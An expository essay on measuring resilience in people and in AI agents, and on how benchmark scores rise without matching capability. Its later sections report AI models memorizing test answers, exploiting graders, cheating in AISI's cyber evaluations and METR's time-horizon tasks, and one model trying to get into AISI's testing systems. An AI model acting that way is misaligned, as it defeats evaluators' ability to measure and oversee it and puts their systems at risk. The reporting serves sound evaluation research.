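If life support needs 70 per cent of normal power, the first hospital is in danger for two and a half hours and the second never is. But if routine surgery has to wait for full power, the first hospital resumes it 10 hours sooner. Anyone who uses the integral should therefore also report the lowest point and the recovery time.

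The integral also works badly for a system that continues in a changed form. If a shop's sales settle permanently at 90 per cent of their old level, it loses 10 percent-hours every hour, so its total loss grows without limit even if the business is sound.

### Asking people how resilient they are

Psychologists usually measure resilience with questionnaires. The Brief Resilience Scale has six statements, such as "I tend to bounce back quickly after hard times", and people rate how much they agree with each. *Examining the clinical validity of the global psychotrauma screen in refugees* reports a reliability of 0.69 for answers given a month apart. It also reports values of 0.80 to 0.91 for Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent people's answers are across the statements.

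Alpha depends heavily on the number of items. If K standardised items correlate at r on average,

alpha = Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r).

Six items need an average correlation of 0.4 to reach an alpha of 0.80, whereas 25 items with an average correlation of only 0.2 reach 0.86. A long questionnaire can therefore look reliable even if its items have little in common. Alpha also varies with the people who answer. Across the studies in *The Association between Resilience and Psychological Distress during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.98 for the 25-item Connor–Davidson Resilience Scale.

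The evidence for validity is weaker. *A methodological review of resilience measurement scales* (Windle, Bennett and Noyes, 2011) examined 15 questionnaires and four revised versions and found no "gold standard". All the questionnaires relied on self-report, and all lacked some information about their quality. Only one of the 15 had data on sensitivity to change, according to *Child and Adolescent Mental Health and Resilience-Focussed Interventions*. Without such data, researchers who find no improvement in a trial can't tell whether the programme failed to make people more resilient or the questionnaire failed to detect that it had.

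Many of the questions on resilience scales are about likely causes of resilience. Repnik, Wagner‐Skacel and Jauk (2026), in *Reverse‐engineering psychological resilience*, had four raters sort the items of 83 scales. About 52 per cent of the items described personality traits and 16 per cent described a person's surroundings, such as supportive friends. Only 32 per cent concerned the process of withstanding or recovering from adversity, or 60 per cent when the researchers gave more weight to frequently cited scales. Having close friends may help someone recover from a loss but does not guarantee recovery.

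The evidence that resilience scales measure something distinct from personality is also poor. Repnik and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which resilience correlated −0.46 with neuroticism and between 0.31 and 0.42 with the other four main personality traits. They also cite a study of adolescents in which resilience scales predicted adaptation to adversity no better than those five traits did. *Individual differences in resilience to stress are associated with affective flexibility* did find high correlations between the three questionnaires that Windle and colleagues rated most highly or that researchers use most, even though two of them ask about helpful traits and one asks about recovery. However, a generally favourable opinion of oneself could also produce these correlations.

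A deeper difficulty is that people can show resilience only under adversity, since it is usually defined as adapting well to a serious threat. A person who has had an easy life can only guess how to rate the statement about bouncing back. Nearly everyone faced a threat during the pandemic, but 31 of the 33 studies in the pandemic review measured resilience and distress at the same time. In those studies, resilience may have protected people from distress, or distressed people may have rated themselves as less resilient.

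Researchers who study people after adversity must decide how bad the event has to be and what counts as adapting well. Windle and colleagues cite a review in which the share of people classed as resilient ranged from 25 to 84 per cent across studies.

### Success in every attempt

Researchers can restart an AI agent or break its tools as often as they like to see how it copes, but they can't inflict a bereavement on people to study their resilience. The simplest test is to give the agent the same task several times under the same conditions. τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, uses a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task.

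If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of success on every task and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding in all of eight attempts at a task (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. Another agent might always succeed on nine tasks in ten and always fail on the tenth. Its average success rate is the same, but its pass^8 is 90 per cent, so the average alone can't distinguish the two agents. Some developers report the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which for the first agent is 1 − 0.1⁸, or almost 100 per cent. That figure is useful to a mathematician who needs only one solution to an open problem, but not to an airline that needs the agent to succeed every time.

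Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files. If p is the share of runs that succeed, a task's outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)².

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1 for consistency, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because the formula measures only agreement between runs. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the study's results. The least accurate agent there succeeds 16.7 per cent of the time and scores 0.80 for consistency, while one that succeeds 50.3 per cent of the time scores 0.55.

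The first version of the study used the wrong estimate of variance, so every task with mixed results scored zero. Four outside readers noticed the error, and the researchers corrected the formula. The corrected version still scores erratic agents too high when there are only five runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but it would average 0.2 because some sets of five runs are lopsided by chance.

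### Rephrased requests and failing tools

Rabanser and colleagues measured robustness by dividing an agent's success rate under changed conditions by its original success rate, capping the score at 1. An agent that falls from 80 to 72 per cent scores 0.90. They reworded each request in five ways, injected faults such as time-outs with a probability of 20 per cent, and changed the format of the data that tools returned, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM".

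Agents coped well with the faults. Eight of the 15 scored 1.00, and the lowest scored 0.81. Rewording caused more trouble, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Most leading models handled reworded requests well on the airline tasks, but some did much worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tasks allow only a few valid actions, which limits the damage from a misreading, whereas on the open web a misreading can lead to an entirely different search.

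These ratios measure only how much of its performance an agent keeps, so a weak agent can score well. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* records a robustness of 0.98 for a model that completed 20.5 per cent of the airline tasks. Readers need the original success rate as well as the ratio.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) varies the number of attempts, the amount of change to the task and the rate of tool failures together, producing a surface instead of a single score. This can reveal failures that separate tests miss, such as when an agent can handle a reworded request or a time-out, but not both at once. Of the faults Gupta tried, limits on how often an agent could call a tool did the most harm, though they lowered results by only 2.5 per cent compared with a mixture of faults.

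### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models released over 24 months improved greatly in accuracy but only slightly in reliability. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability (how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success). The score rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways.

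How large the gap looks depends partly on the scales. The least reliable agent in the tracker has a reliability of 0.69 and an accuracy of 16.7 per cent, while the most reliable has 0.87 and 74.6 per cent. The second agent's accuracy is more than four times as high, but its reliability is only a quarter higher. The gap looks much smaller when measured by the shortfall from a perfect score, which is 70 per cent lower for accuracy and 58 per cent lower for reliability. Reliability starts high because even poor agents tolerate faults well, and consistency tends to dip as an agent moves from failing nearly always to succeeding half the time.

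The lack of progress on GAIA is harder to explain away. The most consistent agent scores 0.87, which it would get if it either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five on 80 per cent of tasks, and split four to one on the rest. The remaining inconsistency matters in practice because an airline could not tell a customer in advance whether the agent would handle their task consistently.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent capable enough never to fail would also be reliable, but note that current agents are far from that point on realistic tasks. Their study covers two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and its newest models are from mid-2026, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 has closed the gap.

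### Recovering from one's own mistakes

In long tasks, many of the disturbances are the agent's own earlier errors. *YC-Bench* (2026) has an agent run a simulated start-up for a year, and some of the clients lose it money. The agent can see only its last 20 turns, so it has to write down which clients to avoid. Agents that don't keep these notes repeat costly mistakes. *RetailBench* (2026) tests whether agents running a shop can recover from their own imperfect decisions. Its agents often gathered too little evidence, reasoned superficially and had no consistent long-term policy.

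Other simulations show how far agents were from managing a business well in mid-2026. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), most leading models struggled to get through 500 simulated days without going bankrupt. *MerchantBench* (2026) tested eight models in 48 runs of a 365-day online shop, where the consequences of an order might appear long after it was placed. The best combination of model and harness ended with 27.3 per cent of the human participants' average net assets. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) has six agents trade with each other in a coffee supply chain for 90 days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but this result compares the models with each other, not with people.

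Final profit is an indirect measure of resilience. An agent may end up poor because it never recovered from one bad purchase, or because it chose mediocre products all year and had nothing to recover from. A more direct test would be to copy a simulation partway through, insert a bad decision into one copy and compare the two afterwards. The difference in daily profit between the copies, added up over time, would be Bruneau's integral for that mistake.

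A long run may also contain no disturbance. *Business Arena* (2026) notes that longer benchmarks have shown that leading models can work coherently for long periods, but that in most of these tests the world stays the same while the agent acts. Such tests measure endurance more than resilience.

### The choice of disturbances

Any resilience score is an average over the disturbances chosen for the test. Suppose agent A keeps 99 per cent of its performance when tools time out and 60 per cent when they return false data, while agent B keeps 85 per cent in both cases. If nine in ten of the test's disturbances are time-outs and the rest are false data, A scores 95 and B scores 85. If only half are time-outs, A scores 79.5 and B is ahead. The right mixture depends on where the agent will work.

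A time-out produces an error message that alerts the agent to the problem, but false data may look normal. *AgentPerturb* (2026) altered four parts of an agent's interaction with its environment, each in three ways, and found that agents rarely questioned altered inputs and often passed on corrupted information without checking it. The near-perfect fault scores in the Princeton study therefore don't extend to every kind of fault.

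The claim that resilience is general would be easier to defend if agents that withstood one disturbance also withstood others. In a rough check across the tracker's 15 agents, scores under tool faults correlate at about 0.64 with scores on reworded requests, but at only 0.30 with scores under changed data formats. Even the higher figure comes mostly from three agents that did badly on both, and so many scores are near the maximum that there is little variation left to correlate. CSET's *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability* addresses the same question for machine-learning models in general.

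Ecology gives a further reason for doubt. Holling cites 30 years of records on Canada's major forest insects. In harsh climates the populations fluctuated widely but survived extremes, while in mild climates they were steadier but coped less well with unusual weather. Holling concluded that the balance between stability and resilience reflects the fluctuations a system has experienced. An agent trained to handle time-outs may similarly be resilient to time-outs and little else. A test can support the claim that an agent keeps 95 per cent of its success rate when a fifth of its tool calls fail. A claim of general resilience would need results from many unrelated kinds of disturbance, including some the developers had not anticipated.

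## How benchmark scores rise without a matching rise in capability

Scores for capability, adaptability, creativity and resilience can all rise for reasons unrelated to the trait. Score inflation is the part of a rise in score that is not matched by a rise in the trait. Suppose a coding model improves from 60 to 70 per cent on a benchmark, but only from 60 to 64 per cent on new problems of the same difficulty. Six of the ten points are then inflation. The benchmark scores are usually public, but getting the scores on new problems requires a held-out test, which few benchmarks have. Most audits therefore show only that inflation could have happened, and a few measure its size.

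Scores inflate in at least five ways, which correspond roughly to Manheim and Garrabrant's forms of Goodhart's law:

| Route | What happens | Closest Goodhart form |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The training data contain test items or their answers | Causal |
| Tuning to the format | Training teaches habits that this particular test rewards | Causal |
| Selective reporting | A developer tests many versions and publishes the best score | Regressional |
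| Faulty graders | The grader rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones | Extremal |
| Exploiting the test | The model gets the score without doing the task | Adversarial |

Contamination and format tuning are causal cases of Goodhart's law because they raise the score without raising the ability it is meant to measure. They are also adversarial cases when a developer does them on purpose.

### Memory and faulty tests in SWE-bench

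SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, became a standard test of coding ability. Each of its 500 problems comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. Hidden tests then check whether the change resolves the issue without breaking anything else.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that the description never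 mentions. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify. Another 5.1 per cent had other flaws.

OpenAI audited only problems that were difficult for o3, so the figure of 59.4 per cent applies to those problems and not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, a model using skill alone could score at most 83.6 per cent. The best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the previous six months, so the leading models were close to that limit.

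Tests that reject correct work lower scores and make further gains a poorer measure of capability, as in the earlier example of an extremal failure. A model fails these problems if it writes its own correct fix but passes if it remembers the original one. As scores approach the limit, more of any further rise has to come from memory.

The leading models had memorized some of the fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter missing from the description, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized roughly which later version of the software introduced that parameter. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced reference fixes or exact details of the descriptions for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem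 when given only its identification number.

OpenAI's audit establishes contamination but doesn't report how many problems each model remembered. As a rough estimate, if GPT-5.2 solved all 31 near-impossible problems from memory, they added 6.2 percentage points to its score. However, the same faulty tests may have rejected correct fixes it wrote for other problems, so its overall score could still have been too low.

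Contamination adds less to the scores of stronger models. If a model would solve a share s of the problems by skill and remembers the answers to a share m, and the two are unrelated, its score is

s + m(1 − s).

If m is 10 per cent, a model that could solve 60 per cent of the questions by skill scores 64 per cent, while one that could solve 90 per cent scores 91 per cent.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation too. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent), while engineers, with five assigned to each task, found 249 (34.1 per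 cent).

Most of these flaws again penalise correct work. But the engineers judged the tests for 9.4 per cent of the tasks lax enough to pass an incomplete fix, while the AI agents put the figure at 4.1 per cent. Lax tests inflate scores directly, here by up to about four points on the agents' estimate or nine on the engineers'.

Roughly a quarter of the benchmark's tasks had tests that were too strict or descriptions that were vague or misleading. A model that failed all of these would score at most about 76 per cent, yet the best model scored 80.3. It must have passed some of them by remembering the fix, finding it or guessing what the tests checked for. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied existing solutions.

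Broken tasks can't account for all of the progress. If they make up 30 per cent of the benchmark, they contributed at most 30 points of the 57-point rise. At least 27 points came from tasks in which the audit found no fault, although contamination could have raised scores on those too.

### Publishing the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena ranks models by public vote. A user writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The Arena then gives each model a strength π, such that model i beats model j with probability

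πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ),

and converts the strengths into scores. On the usual scale, which comes from chess, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 17 points means winning about 52 per cent of the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Between January and March 2025, Google had 10 private versions and academic laboratories had none.

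The best of several noisy scores overstates the quality of the winner, as in the earlier example of a company that builds 100 versions of a coding model. To measure the effect, the researchers submitted two copies of one model without telling the Arena they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

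If the margins of error are 95 per cent margins, the standard deviation of a score is about 11 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average two standard deviations above the mean. If Meta's 27 versions were equally good, the top score would therefore be roughly 21 points too high through luck alone, probably enough to gain several places.

In practice the versions differ, so picking the highest scorer also tends to pick a better model, and part of its lead is real. Singh and colleagues simulated this case but report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Both figures include some real improvement. The leaderboard could also be misleading because the Arena did not guarantee that the version it listed was the one the company offered to customers.

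Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard and had complained to the Arena about how rarely one of them appeared. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies does not depend on anyone's opinion of the Arena.

### Training on a test's own kind of question

The same study tested what happens when a developer trains on data from the Arena. The researchers trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters in the same way, except for the share of Arena conversations in the training data. They then used GPT-4o to compare its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. As a check, they also ran MMLU, the general knowledge test:

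| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena. The experiment only partly supports this, because MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions about facts, and practice at answering chat requests is unlikely to improve a model's knowledge of law or chemistry. The model may have become better at answering open-ended requests in general. Testing this would have required human votes on similar requests from outside the Arena.

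The Arena is harder to memorise than a fixed benchmark because users submit new prompts, but memorisation is still possible. About 7 per cent of the prompts Cohere received from the Arena in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. Companies with many models on the Arena receive more of these prompts, and Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. Practice on similar games gives a similar advantage even when no items are repeated, and may explain part of the progress on ARC-AGI.

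### Passing without doing the task

An AI agent can sometimes raise its score without prior knowledge of the benchmark by gaining access to the grader or the answers during the test. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated auditor to look for such weaknesses. The auditor had to run each benchmark through the official procedure and could use only information and actions available to a model during the test.

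The auditor got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task. The nine included SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. The auditor found 219 flaws, most of which affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The most damaging were basic design decisions, such as running the agent and the grader in the same environment. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an earlier audit in which the Berkeley team scored 100 per cent on six of eight benchmarks, about 98 per cent on GAIA and 73 per cent on OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software.

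Patching a benchmark almost always stopped the original exploit, but when the auditor tried again, its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four already separated the agent from the grader well. Three rounds of patching reduced the share of exploitable tasks to below 10 per cent on all four and to zero on two.

These audits show how far a score could rise without any skill, but they don't show that published scores are inflated by that much. A weakness inflates a model's score only if the model finds and uses it, and many models never do. Wang and colleagues cite one that did, IQuest-Coder. Its developers reported 81.4 per cent on SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from existing fixes. If it could have solved none of those problems itself, its score should have been about 61 per cent, so the inflation was at most about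 20 points.

However, they misstate OpenAI's audit when they report that over half of the sampled problems had tests that incorrect solutions could pass. OpenAI mainly found tests that could reject correct solutions.

An agent can also benefit from a bad grader without trying to, like the agents that passed airline booking tasks by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a 2025 conference presentation, reports that more than half of the agent benchmarks it examined had implementation flaws.

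### How often models try to cheat

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models try such shortcuts unprompted. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters while staying within stated limits. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published in July 2026, counts any action outside those limits as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive. Every model tested attempted it. The Decoder reports at least one attempt in 14.1 per cent of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often.

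These rates limit how much cheating could have inflated the scores. Even if every attempt had succeeded on a task the model would otherwise have failed, GPT-5.4's success rate would have been about 14 points too high. The true limit is somewhat higher because an automated monitor counted the attempts and may have missed some. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and knows of no successful cheating in them.

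That review takes time, and there is no obvious shortcut. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and went ahead anyway. One model, given a task that a configuration error had made impossible, tried to get into AISI's testing systems, triggering a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems.

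### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) could not give a reliable result for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model, because the model cheated in pre-release tests. METR used the tasks from which it estimates time horizons. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, these are more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time.

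METR defines cheating as raising the result by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In some runs, for example, the model obtained information about the tests or the expected answer that it was not supposed to have. The estimate depends on how these runs count:

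| Treatment of cheating runs | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The way testers count cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at the longest tasks, solving three honestly, failing two honestly and cheating on five. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if the tester ignores those attempts and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. In the first case, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time is shorter than these tasks. In the other two, it is longer than any task METR has, so METR must estimate it by extending a curve.

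Each treatment also has its own bias. Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the runs out removes evidence unevenly, and in this case it left no data for several informative long tasks. If models cheat more when a task is too hard for them, most of the excluded runs would otherwise have failed, so the estimated horizon is too long.

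The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Ho and colleagues estimate that time horizons double around every five months, so this difference corresponds to almost two years of progress. According to Transformer, GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 by the usual method.

METR did not treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that the model could not fully automate AI research on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend. METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

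### A search for gaming across many benchmarks

These cases come from audits designed to find problems, so they don't show how much inflation is typical. Ho and colleagues looked for inflation across many benchmarks, using the method that places models and benchmarks on one scale. They divided the benchmarks into those that companies had "optimised for" and the rest, and estimated each model's capability separately from each set. If companies had been gaming the tests, the estimates from the first set should be higher.

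It did, by 0.12 units, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers compared it with the differences from dividing the benchmarks at random. Across versions of this comparison, the p-value (the share of random divisions with a difference at least as large) ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. Leading models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so 0.12 units is about two and a half months of progress. The paper calls it a sixth of a year, but 0.12 divided by 0.55 is slightly more than a fifth.

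A test this small can miss a fair amount of inflation. The researchers used only recent benchmarks to keep the two sets similar in difficulty, which left nine in one set and ten in the other. If the random differences follow a normal distribution, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that the gap would have had to be roughly 0.19 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress, to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The result is therefore good evidence against inflation of a year or more, but not against inflation of two or three months.

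The definition of "optimised for" also weakens the test. It includes any benchmark on which any of eight companies had ever published a score, even if no one trained for it. Companies may also have trained on tasks that resemble the unreported benchmarks, and the test would not detect inflation that affected both sets equally. The researchers tried to avoid models heavily optimised for one benchmark, where inflation is likely to be worst. Their data end in 2025, before the 2026 evaluations in which cheating by agents caused so much trouble.

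### Rewriting the questions

A more direct check for contamination is to change the questions. A model that remembers the answers should do worse on new versions of the same difficulty. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview using CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about charts, and reports the results in the contamination chapter of its *System Card* (2026). According to *Benchmark Contamination*, an online summary, Anthropic altered the questions or images by hand and tested three models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, on both the original and altered versions.

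All three scored higher on the rewritten questions. *Section 6*, from the same online summary, reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.2 per cent on the originals and 85.1 per cent on the new ones. Memorising the exact questions therefore probably added little to the original score.

The main uncertainty is whether the two versions were equally hard. The rise in all three scores suggests that the new questions were slightly easier. If they were five points easier and memory had added three points to the original score, the results would look almost the same. The test also checks only for remembered items, so a model that had trained on thousands of similar charts would do well on both versions.

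Anthropic used a different check for SWE-bench, where rewriting is harder. A Claude model compared each fix with the reference one and estimated the probability that the tested model had memorized the reference fix, allowing for similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed suspicious fixes at increasingly strict thresholds. Pass rates stayed stable, and Mythos Preview remained ahead of the other models.

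This result and OpenAI's audit can both be right, although they seem to conflict. OpenAI showed that models remember some fixes, and Anthropic's result suggests that such memories don't explain its model's lead. However, a filter that looks for copied code could miss a remembered hint, such as the parameter that GPT-5.2 recalled. *How good is Mythos?*, an independent analysis, put Mythos Preview a month or two ahead of the trend on many good benchmarks but about three months ahead on SWE-Bench Pro, and mentioned memorisation as a concern. If memorisation explained the whole difference, it would have added one or two months to the model's lead on SWE-Bench Pro.

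Anthropic found many of the images from MMMU-Pro, an image-based test, in its training data. It could not easily make new versions of equal difficulty, so it left the benchmark out of its results. Rewritten questions therefore tend to exist for benchmarks that are easy to rewrite, which may not be the most contaminated ones.

### How large the inflation is

Few studies put a number on inflation, and they use different units:

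| Kind of test | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Long agent tasks | Cheating runs as successes or as failures | Time horizon at least 24 times as long |
| Coding with fixes within reach | With and without copied answers, IQuest-Coder | Up to 20 percentage points |
| Public votes | Two identical copies | 17 Arena points |
| Questions about charts | Original and rewritten questions | None detected |
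| 19 recent benchmarks together | Reported by companies or not | About two and a half months of progress, not significant |

The gap between score and capability is largest in tests where an agent works for a long time in an environment that also contains the grader or the answers. Scores on these tests can become almost unrelated to skill, and evaluators must review what the agent did to tell whether its score reflects skill. Time horizon estimates are especially sensitive to this problem because a few long tasks determine the estimate for a leading model.

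When models are ranked by public vote, testing several versions privately and publishing only the best score raises that score by perhaps 20 points through luck. This can change the order of closely matched models but hardly affects comparisons between generations. On fixed questions with short answers, the one careful test found no sign of inflated scores, although it covered only one benchmark and checked only for exact memorization.

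Combining many benchmarks partly protects against inflated scores, because a fault in one has little effect on the total. If one benchmark in 19 made a model look a year more advanced than it was, a simple average would move by less than three weeks. This protection fails when one cause raises many scores at once. For example, a model with a general tendency to cheat would score too high across a set of agent benchmarks with weak graders. A high score on a single agent benchmark is weak evidence of capability unless someone has checked how the model got it.

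## Training directly on a measure of a broad trait

A model can also raise its benchmark score legitimately, by training on tasks like those in the benchmark. Whether this improves the broad trait depends on transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that were not part of the training. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, distinguish near transfer, between closely related skills such as algebra and geometry, from far transfer, between loosely related ones such as algebra and Chinese. Anyone who says that training has raised general capability or creativity is claiming far transfer.

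### Practice on intelligence tests

The oldest evidence comes from people, who usually do better on an intelligence test the second time they take it. Scharfen, Jansen and Holling (2018) cite an analysis of 75 samples in which the average gain was 0.24 standard deviations, or about 3.6 IQ points. A larger review by Scharfen, Peters and Holling (2018) found that scores stopped rising after the third test.

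To find out whether such gains reflect general ability, te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier (2007) combined 64 studies of people who had taken intelligence tests more than once, 26,990 people in total. Each part of an intelligence test has a g loading, which is its correlation with the general factor. If practice raised general ability, scores should rise most on the parts with the highest loadings, but they rose least on those parts. The correlation between loadings and gains was −1.00 after statistical corrections, as te Nijenhuis and colleagues (2014) note.

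A correlation of −1 between the gains and the subtests' g loadings doesn't quite prove that general ability stayed the same. Suppose practice adds 6 − 5λ points to a subtest with loading λ, and a small rise in general ability adds another λ points. The total gain is 6 − 4λ, which still correlates at −1 with the loading. The result does show that most of the gain came from something other than g, such as familiarity with the questions.

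### Brain training

Unlike retesting, training programmes are meant to improve people's thinking in general. In *Putting brain training to the test* (Owen, Hampshire and colleagues, 2010), 11,430 people trained online for six weeks. One group practised reasoning and planning, another practised a wider range of tasks that included memory and attention, and a control group looked up answers to obscure questions. The trained groups improved at every task they practised, but the improvement did not carry over to separate tests, even closely related ones. After training, the group that had practised memory could recall 0.03 more digits on average, while the control group could recall 0.2 more.

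The training may have been too light, since the minimum was ten minutes three times a week, about three hours in all. But *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* reports the same pattern in a three-month trial of a commercial app with 103 healthy older adults. A trial of that size would usually miss a benefit smaller than about half a standard deviation, so reviews that pool many trials are more informative.

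Gobet and Sala describe an analysis of 14 earlier meta-analyses, with 332 samples and nearly 22,000 participants. The training programmes included working-memory exercises, video games, music and chess. Far transfer averaged 0.12 standard deviations across all the studies. It fell to zero when the researchers corrected for unpublished results and kept only studies with active control groups, whose members do another engaging activity and so may also expect to improve. Near transfer was still present in comparisons with active control groups.

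Not every reviewer agrees. *Can we enhance working memory?* lists seven meta-analyses that reported transferable benefits, and a reanalysis of two of them that attributed their results to passive control groups and a failure to allow for initial differences between groups. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* discusses a review of 145 comparisons that found a gain of 0.10 in adults' nonverbal ability against treated controls, and 0.20 against untreated ones. In four of the five studies with the largest effects, the control group's scores fell, for no clear reason, by more than the trained group's scores rose. The disagreement is therefore between no benefit and a benefit of one or two IQ points.

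### Teaching to a test, and teaching

Teachers whose schools are judged by a test are in a position closer to an AI developer's, because they know which score matters. In the 1990s, Kentucky began to reward and penalise schools for their results on a new state test. Fourth-graders' mathematics scores on that test rose by 0.61 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, but by only 0.17 on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal exam with no consequences for schools. In reading, the state scores rose by 0.76 between 1992 and 1994, while the federal scores did not rise. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared the mathematics results in 1998 and concluded that much of the gain on the state test was inflation. Some of the gap could reflect differences in what the two exams cover, but gains on the state test were supposed to show that pupils had become better at mathematics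 in general.

An earlier study by Koretz and colleagues (1991) deals with that doubt more directly. When a large school district replaced one commercial achievement test with another, third-graders' mathematics scores immediately fell by about half a school year, but four years later they were back at the old level. The researchers then gave the discarded test to a sample of pupils, who scored about half a year below the pupils who had taken it when it counted. Pupils did better on whichever test their teachers were preparing them for.

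Yet schooling itself does raise intelligence scores. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 142 estimates from 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people, and found a gain of about one to five IQ points for each extra year, as *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* reports. The size depends on the comparison:

| Extra year | How researchers isolate its effect | Gain in IQ points |
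|---|---|---|
| Starting school a year earlier | Compare children born just before and just after the cut-off date for entry | 5.23 |
| Staying at school a year longer | Compare people before and after a change in the leaving age | 2.06 |
| A year of higher education | Compare people with the same earlier test score | 1.20 |

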